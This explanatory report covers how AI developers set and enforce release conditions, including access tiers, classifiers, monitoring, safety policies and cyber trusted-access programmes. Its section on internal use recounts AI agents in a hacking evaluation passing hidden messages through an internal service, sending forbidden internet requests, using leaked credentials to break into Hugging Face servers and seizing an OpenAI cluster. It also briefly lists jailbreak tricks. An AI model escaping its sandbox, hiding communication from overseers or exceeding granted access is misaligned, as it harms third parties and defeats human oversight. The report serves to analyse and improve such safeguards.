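# Conditions on the Release of AI Models: How Access Limits, Monitoring and Rollback Are Designed, Enforced and Checked

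## What it means to release a model with conditions

In a conditional release, a developer deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) model only while stated limits, safeguards or reporting duties are in force. The conditions may set who can use the model, which requests it will answer, how long the developer keeps records of use, and what would make the developer withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US company Anthropic offered one trained model under two names and two sets of conditions. The public got Claude Fable 5, with filters that pass flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those filters lifted.

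### Models, systems and deployment

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Its abilities depend mainly on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training on a very large set of examples. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

Most people use AI models only as part of a larger system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Many release conditions are built into the system. A login page can restrict who gets access, a filter can block a question and a log can record it, all without changing the model's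 weights.

Deploying a model means making it available for use, even if only to the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long-running tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring and then partly restored access.

### Why a hosted model can be withdrawn and a published one cannot

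A developer that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users reach the model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Requests come from accounts the developer can identify. Filters may inspect each request before the model answers and each answer afterwards, and the developer may keep a record of the exchange. The developer can intervene at any of these points. It can also change its rules quickly without asking users to install anything, and it can withdraw the model by no longer serving answers.

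A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls. Requests run on other people's machines, and users can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues point out that download sites can delete the files, which deters casual users, but that a determined person can still find a copy. The developer also can't make anyone install a corrected version.

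*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) attributes the difference to a model being both information and a tool. Hosting lets people use the tool without holding the information they would need to rebuild it. Shevlane divides the resulting controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer worried about medical diagnosis could vet its users and turn away anyone who wants the model for that purpose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls, which would otherwise be largely ineffective.

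Publishing only part of a model does not separate its good uses from its harmful ones. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that its developers at Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users could produce no text unless they found substitute code online, which let them produce everything the model was capable of. Developers also cannot take back what they have disclosed or stop recipients from passing it on.

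Hosting a model has drawbacks, and developers do it for reasons besides safety. When OpenAI (2020) offered its GPT-3 models only through an API, it listed revenue as its first reason, followed by the expense of running such large models and the ability to respond to misuse. Published weights, by contrast, let researchers and small firms study and adapt models they could never afford to train. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risks. Shevlane answers that the developer need not decide on access, since governments could regulate those decisions or other bodies could take them over. That is right in principle, but whoever runs the servers still has to carry out the decisions.

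### The range of release options

Solaiman sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Bengio and colleagues list seven, for example by separating an API that only answers requests from one that also lets customers retrain the model. For someone setting conditions, most of the practical differences are between four positions.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do afterwards | Example |
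|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Filter, watch, pause or end use | OpenAI's model for long-running tasks |
| Selected partners | Organisations that the developer has approved | The same, and drop a single partner | Claude Mythos 5 |
| General access with safeguards | Anyone who signs up | The same, for all users at once | Claude Fable 5 |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Improve later versions, with no hold on existing copies | DeepSeek R1 |

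A model can occupy more than one of these positions at a time, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. Anthropic used fewer filters where it limited access, which is natural because a developer that knows its users needs fewer filters than one that serves everyone. A developer can also move a model from one position to another. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from a coalition of companies and civil society groups, advises developers to try the most advanced models in limited, experimental settings and study the effects before considering full deployment. A developer that widens access in this way can narrow it if something goes wrong, but not after it publishes the weights.

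### The kinds of condition

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, sorts safeguards into five types in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). Two types change the model itself, one by limiting what it knows (for example, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data) and the other by training it to refuse. But a user can restore missing knowledge by retraining the model or supplying the information in a request. Developers therefore rely more on measures applied after deployment, which make up most of the conditions in practice.

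Access limits restrict who can use a model. For GPT-3, OpenAI reviewed every proposed application before it went live, considering how open-ended and risky it was and who would use it. The company cut off access for uses such as harassment and spam.

Blocking works on single requests. The usual tool is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those that look dangerous. After a flag, the developer can refuse the request, or fall back to a weaker model and notify the user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. It also said that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would flag some harmless requests (false positives).

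A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. People have translated harmful requests into Morse code or Swahili, or split a forbidden task into several innocent-looking questions. Bengio and colleagues note that many leading models now resist most of the older tricks, but new ones keep appearing. One crowd-sourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of forbidden behaviour, so it is far more useful to an attacker than one that gets a single answer. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely. It says it aims to make the remaining ones so slow and difficult that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

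Developers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, in which people or AI systems try to defeat a model's safeguards. A successful attack shows that the safeguards have a weakness, which the developer can then fix. Failure to find a weakness is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because the result depends on the red team's skill, time and level of access.

Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that a filter misses when it checks a single request. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly to find attacks that spread over many requests. Some misuse is still hard to detect, and Bengio and colleagues warn that cutting off suspicious users can also hinder useful safety research.

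Reporting duties require a developer to tell someone else what it finds. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, have committed to track serious incidents and report them to the EU AI Office.

Finally, a trigger is a condition set in advance that leads to a rollback (a return to an earlier version), a suspension, or a delay in the next stage of a release. An early and rather loose example dates from August 2019, when OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of a smaller version could change this. OpenAI did not specify how much misuse would count, and without a threshold, outsiders cannot check whether a trigger has been met.

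### Who sets the conditions

The developer usually sets the conditions in its own safety policy, which makes them quick to write and to change. In August 2026 OpenAI described its original policy, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems capable of autonomous hacking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That revision was meant to tighten the rules, but developers may also want to loosen them. Anthropic, for example, has said that it wants to narrow Fable 5's filters as soon as it can. Either kind of change may be well founded, but outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a revision is justified or just convenient for the developer.

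Governments set conditions by law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code. The company wrote the framework itself, but in response to outside requirements.

Some release conditions are set by agreements, which fall between company policy and law. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government and planned to widen access in consultation with it. Terms of service are agreements between a developer and its customers, and they apply the 30-day retention rule to business users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested giving some decisions to a neutral party, a "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may worry about losing it if they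 publish unflattering results, and a board would remove at least the appearance of that pressure.

### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes the purpose as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages, releasing the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". With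 GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and controlled who could use the model instead of staggering its release. From 2023, companies introduced safety policies that tied stronger safeguards to measured dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, which later grew to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Two months after the April release, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first public model of a class it had initially deemed too dangerous to release, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored it.

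### The tasks, and a question to carry through them

A developer first decides which conditions a model needs. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, treats pre-deployment testing as the step that informs both the release conditions and the design of the safeguards. The developer then chooses who gets access and in what order, builds safeguards to block dangerous requests, and tests whether they work. After release, it monitors use and fixes, rolls back or withdraws the model if something goes wrong. Several of these steps are impossible once the weights are published, so a release of this kind needs its own conditions. The remaining questions are how the European Union and US states make conditions binding, how the US government controls releases, and how outsiders can check whether the safeguards still work.

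GPT-2 shows why that checking is hard. When OpenAI published the largest version, after nine months of staged release, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The staged release may have prevented misuse. The last stage may also have added little danger, since people surveyed by partners at Cornell University rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public. Misuse may also have gone undetected. Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low a rate to rely on alone.

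Hosting let OpenAI see much more of how its models were used, but when it looked back on two years of its API, it found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. A developer that watches only for the harms it expects can therefore miss others and still have a clean record, so a clean record is weak evidence that a condition is working.

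## Deciding which conditions a release needs

Before a release there is no record of misuse, so a developer has to choose its conditions from a description of how harm could occur and from tests of what the model can do. Many developers have published how they do this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published safety policy, and several of those companies have since issued new versions. The policies make quite different commitments, but they follow similar steps in a similar order.

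### From a threat to a decision

The work starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, what they would need, and where the model would help them. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind traces the main paths from a model to severe harm, then defines a threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, as the minimum set of abilities a model would need for one of those paths. It has set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for cyberattacks, for large-scale manipulation, and for AI that speeds up AI research. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, for risks that are significant but less severe.

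A harm missing from the list gets no threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would deal with manipulation through its terms of service and usage monitoring, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google DeepMind has since added a threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has risk tiers for it.

The developer then measures the model's capabilities. Google DeepMind tries to test its models with the tools and computing power that a determined user would add, because a model tested without them can look weaker than the systems people will build with it. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought the effect was probably small, but errors of this kind all make a finding that the model is safe more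 likely.

The next step is to compare the model with the threshold. Models improve between full assessments, so Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold that a model should reach before it gets to the critical level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold. That is sensible if the alert came too early, but outsiders would want the company to explain the change.

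The safeguards come in two groups. Deployment measures, such as safety training and monitoring, apply to ordinary use of the model. Security measures protect the weights, because anyone who steals them escapes every other condition.

The developer then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For a model at a critical level, Google DeepMind bases this estimate on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. A safety case for a biology filter might claim that a novice with the model could get little closer to making a pathogen than a novice without it. The developer would split that into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. One might be that the filter catches nearly all the relevant questions, and another that staff would notice anyone who got past it. A reader can then see how much of the argument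 depends on any one test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways at each new level of capability.

The last step is to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind weighs how well the safeguards work, how wide the deployment is, what other public models can do and what has gone wrong before. It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, an internal body must approve the safety case before a broad deployment. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and finds limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

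### Four policies compared

| Company and version | What triggers a condition | Who decides | If the safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.3 (May 2026) | Capability thresholds, such as help with novel chemical or biological weapons, or AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | The company; a separate trust can request outside review | The company may pause, but no longer promises to |
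| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025, under revision) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Leadership, advised by a safety group and overseen by a board committee | No release at High; at Critical, development needs safeguards too |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | An alert threshold, then a Tracked or Critical level | An internal governance body | The risk does not count as acceptable, so no broad release |
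| Meta (February 2025) | Significant help with a catastrophic scenario ("High"), or being what uniquely makes it possible ("Critical") | Senior managers | No release at High; development stops at Critical |

OpenAI's entry is the least settled. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to be the latest published version, but OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the document. In late September the company was still working on a framework to document its newer practices. Anyone judging an OpenAI release from that autumn therefore has to read the 2025 text alongside a series of later posts, which are mostly stricter.

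The old framework still had an effect. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run of that stage on hold. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) also reports that the board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee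 had twice formally requested a delay to a model.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The same policy rewrite introduced a public list of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside review of those reports and to approve the reviewers. Outsiders may now learn more about the risks, but without the pledge they have less to hold the company to if the safeguards are late.

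### Claude Opus 4: acting before the threshold was certain

In May 2025 Anthropic had to choose release conditions for Claude Opus 4 without a clear measurement of its capabilities. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) requests and protecting the weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 called for defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. A model needed ASL-3 if it had reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet established that it was far enough below one. Anthropic had established this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not for Opus 4, so it released Opus 4 under ASL-3.

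Wrongly choosing ASL-2 would have been harder to undo than applying ASL-3 safeguards unnecessarily. The unneeded safeguards would have blocked some harmless questions and used some extra computing power, but Anthropic could have removed them later, as it said it might. If it had wrongly chosen ASL-2, it could have tightened the safeguards afterwards, but it could not have taken back whatever help people had already received. Anthropic also said that starting early let it test and refine the safeguards before it needed them.

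Anthropic based its choice of safeguards on a threat model in which someone uses the AI model throughout a weapons project and gets help beyond what is available without such models. Such a project has many stages, so the person would have to question the model repeatedly. Only a universal jailbreak would keep working for that long, so Anthropic concentrated on those. It left narrower jailbreaks out of scope, along with single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

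Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 focus on long chains of requests, and an assessor can work out from this what would count as a failure. A method that reliably drew out detailed help with many stages of making sarin would count, but a screenshot of the model giving sarin's formula would not. The focus on long chains also gives the developer more than one chance to catch an attacker, because someone who must keep asking is easier to notice. Anthropic therefore paired its classifiers with wider monitoring and a way to retrain the classifiers on each jailbreak it found.

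The threat model probably fits a novice better than an expert. Someone who already has most of the knowledge and is stuck on one step might need only one good answer, and the ASL-3 measures did not aim to prevent that. By design, they also did not address cyberattacks. To protect the model weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the company might notice. But in the same month, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders. This may be realistic, since such people are very hard to stop, but it made the ASL-3 standard slightly weaker when it first applied to a model than it had been a few weeks earlier.

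Uncertainty of this kind has since become common. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. OpenAI also based its decision on Astra on a level it could not rule out. Developers therefore often apply conditions because they cannot show that a model is below the threshold. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, though a developer can still meet it too easily by testing too little.

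### When a rival releases without safeguards

Several policies let a developer relax its conditions because of what competitors have released. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind considers competitors' models in its risk assessment, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Meta's 2025 framework builds a similar idea into its threshold by classifying a model as Critical only if it uniquely makes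 a catastrophe possible.

The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard only helps if it denies attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. If another model offers the same assistance without filters, adding them annoys legitimate users and protects almost nobody. Google DeepMind notes that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic went further when it dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals continue, presumably because the careful developer loses its influence over the technology.

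However, two developers with similar models could each use the other's weak safeguards to justify their own, even though neither would have weakened its safeguards first. The developer making the comparison also benefits from finding that the other model is "similarly capable", and the term is vague enough to make that easy. A second unprotected model can also add risk if it is cheaper, easier to use or available to more people than the first.

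The argument for relaxing conditions in response to a rival's release seems strongest when the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall them. It is much weaker when the rival hosts the model, since it could repair or withdraw it within days. A clause that allows relaxation should therefore stop applying once the rival's model is repaired or withdrawn. The most useful part of OpenAI's version is the duty to announce any change, because outsiders could then dispute the justification. Google DeepMind treats competitors' models as one consideration among several, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether those models had changed a decision.

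A common threshold would remove much of the need for such clauses. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed one that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed limits on capability. The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be or how a developer would pass it.

### Internal use as a deployment of its own

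Most of these conditions apply to public release. Google DeepMind, for example, requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, although its requirements also cover high-risk internal use of AI that could accelerate AI research. A company's staff are few, known and mostly well-meaning, so they are less likely than the public to misuse a model. But this does little to reduce danger from the model's own behaviour. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses. The clearest evidence for this is an incident at OpenAI three months before the paper.

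In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, chiefly a research model it did not plan to release. In the test, ExploitGym, AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) have to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. So that the agents could install software, OpenAI connected the sandboxes to an internal service called Artifactory, which had limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents learned to leave each other messages in Artifactory and to send internet requests through it.

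The agents then looked for answers on other companies' systems. On July 10 an agent shared 14 exposed passwords or keys for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next few days the agents used previously unknown flaws to break into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. By July 19 they had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The investigation that uncovered all this did not start until a security alert that day.

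In late May, one OpenAI team had already seen an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access. In early July the security team rebuilt Artifactory after an outage and the tests resumed, but the people leading the response to the outage did not know how the agents had been communicating. The test itself also contributed to the problem. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and the set-up gave them no safe way to do so.

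OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for these tests to see what the models could do. This is a difficulty for the whole procedure, because measuring a model against a threshold means running it at its most capable and least restrained. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by more than a factor of 100. It also found that its current monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The second finding is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

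The monitor was not running on these tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, uses tools in this kind of training or in evaluations. For Astra, the rule covers all tool use. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

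In November OpenAI went further and described three stages for a model (research, staff use and public release) in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the precautions at each stage. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Staff use is much riskier because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before that stage OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it, and installs the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have. Public release brings more evaluations and, for the most capable models, tests by outside parties. The internal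 safety group may check the decisions at each stage, under the board committee's oversight.

These reviews can't catch everything, so staff use is partly a test too. Limited staff use exposed the faults in OpenAI's model for long-running tasks. How quickly people act on an alarm also matters. On September 20, an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a gap in the network settings. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August, the company had said that for its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It is unclear whether this alert was in that class, and an assessor would need to know before deciding whether OpenAI had followed its rule.

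A simpler condition would be a fixed waiting period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version's weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, perhaps starting at 10 and rising to 90. A waiting period does not guarantee good tests, but an auditor could check it by counting days, whereas most of the conditions above are harder to check.

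### How a badly chosen condition shows itself

If a threshold is vague, two careful readers can disagree about whether the same model meets it. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, one threshold referred to AI that would compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. A company could double its researchers' productivity well before it doubled the speed of improvement, because research also depends on computing power. Within six weeks, Anthropic settled on the speed at which capabilities improve.

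Other conditions are precise but nobody can measure them. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for evaluations with a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would trigger them well before it became dangerous. In a 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that its methods could not give such predictions confidently and that it had relied on rough estimates in one area. It also found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Small breaches and workarounds like these often mean that the condition needs rewriting, though a developer can also use them to justify loosening a rule that was merely inconvenient.

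A policy can also define its thresholds but say little about how good the safeguards must be, in which case almost any filter could satisfy the condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that its safeguards sections generally gave no level of assurance and that the document was therefore not much of a commitment.

A safeguard aimed at the wrong threat is harder to spot, because it may work as designed. OpenAI's monitoring before July 2026 may have worked on the training runs and staff use it covered, but the agents broke out of tests it did not cover. One way to catch this mismatch is to ask which step in the threat model each condition would interrupt. Blocking universal jailbreaks interrupts a novice's long series of questions about a weapon, but it would not have interrupted any step of the July incident at OpenAI, in which the models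 did the damage themselves and no outside user was involved.

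## Choosing who gets access, and in what order

A filter that blocks attackers can also block defenders. Before repairing a flaw in a web server, a security team often has to write an exploit (the code that carries out an attack) to show that an attacker could use the flaw. A request for help writing that code can look the same whoever sends it, so a developer that wants to help only defenders has to know who is asking. Trusted access programmes vet users and give those who pass a model with some safeguards removed. The developer has to decide who gets access first, what to check about them, which safeguards to remove and when to let in more people.

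### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations. The model had already found thousands of serious security vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

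Anthropic ranked candidates mainly by how much damage an attack on their software could do. When it added about 150 organisations in June, it estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group extended access to the power, water and healthcare sectors, and many of its members were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

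This seems a reasonable way to ration a scarce and dangerous tool, since one repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs the repair. But it puts a small hospital that runs its own unusual systems near the end of the queue, even if the hospital is highly exposed to attack.

### One model with different safeguards lifted

In June, Glasswing partners moved to Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic also planned a third version of the same model for a small number of life scientists, with the biology and chemistry filters removed and the cybersecurity filters left on.

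Each group therefore loses only the safeguard that gets in the way of its work. A gene therapy researcher, for example, has no need to break into servers. Separating the permissions limits what a dishonest user, or a thief with a stolen password, could do with any one account. The launch announcement calls the biology version Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another, so anyone checking a customer's access should look at which filters are off, not the product name.

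Anthropic had said in April that wider release would depend on better safeguards. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed the highly robust safeguards needed for general access. A week later it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. Anthropic had probably given up on precision for the time being. On June 2 it had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's filters were broad enough to catch most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones. That choice is defensible, but "when the safeguards are ready" is a poor condition for widening access if the developer can change what counts as ready in a week.

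In August Anthropic also widened access by giving more people the model's results without letting them interact with it. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A customer who receives only a finished repair can't ask the model for an exploit. A list of unrepaired flaws would still help an attacker who scanned somebody else's code, so this approach relies on checking that the customer owns the code.

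### What applicants have to show

At the June launch, Anthropic manager Dianne Penn said there was no clear timeline for a broader programme of vetted access (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). The programme opened on October 6. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it has three tiers and replaced both Glasswing and an older scheme for less capable models. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

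| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | The same on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

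("Red team" has its older meaning here, of people who attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find the weak points.)

Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), sets out the evidence needed for each tier. For the Defense tier, an individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie, and an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, a testing firm needs outside proof that it does this work, such as an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, has public information about its services, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test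 in advance. For the Specialized tier, applicants must explain what they cannot do in the tier below, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Approved users also accept limits on what they do. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and physical damage. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission for each service it sells, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let the firm's customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic generally keeps records of use, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

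Much of this depends on what applicants say about themselves. Anthropic can check a registration number or an accreditation against a public source, and its software can enforce some rules, such as cutting off an organisation that exceeds its user limit on the API from every workspace until it complies. But under the guide, the organisation itself attests that it runs background checks on staff and controls their devices. If Anthropic finds out that an applicant lied, the attestation makes it easier to remove them.

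### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives defenders a general model without the filters around it, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work. OpenAI controls access through identity checks, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. From September 1, it also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device.

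Removing filters made little difference to some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login or gain extra privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters and 2.0% in the Blue tier, without them, because it had also been trained to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The test covers the most sensitive work, so the Blue tier probably helps more with everyday defence than these figures suggest. A customer told that a developer has "removed the guardrails" still has reason to ask whether that means the filters, the trained refusals or both. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models.

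OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra, whose development it had slowed over the summer, to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on September 3. Paying customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A lead of a few days gives defenders too little time to repair much. The more important restriction was that OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

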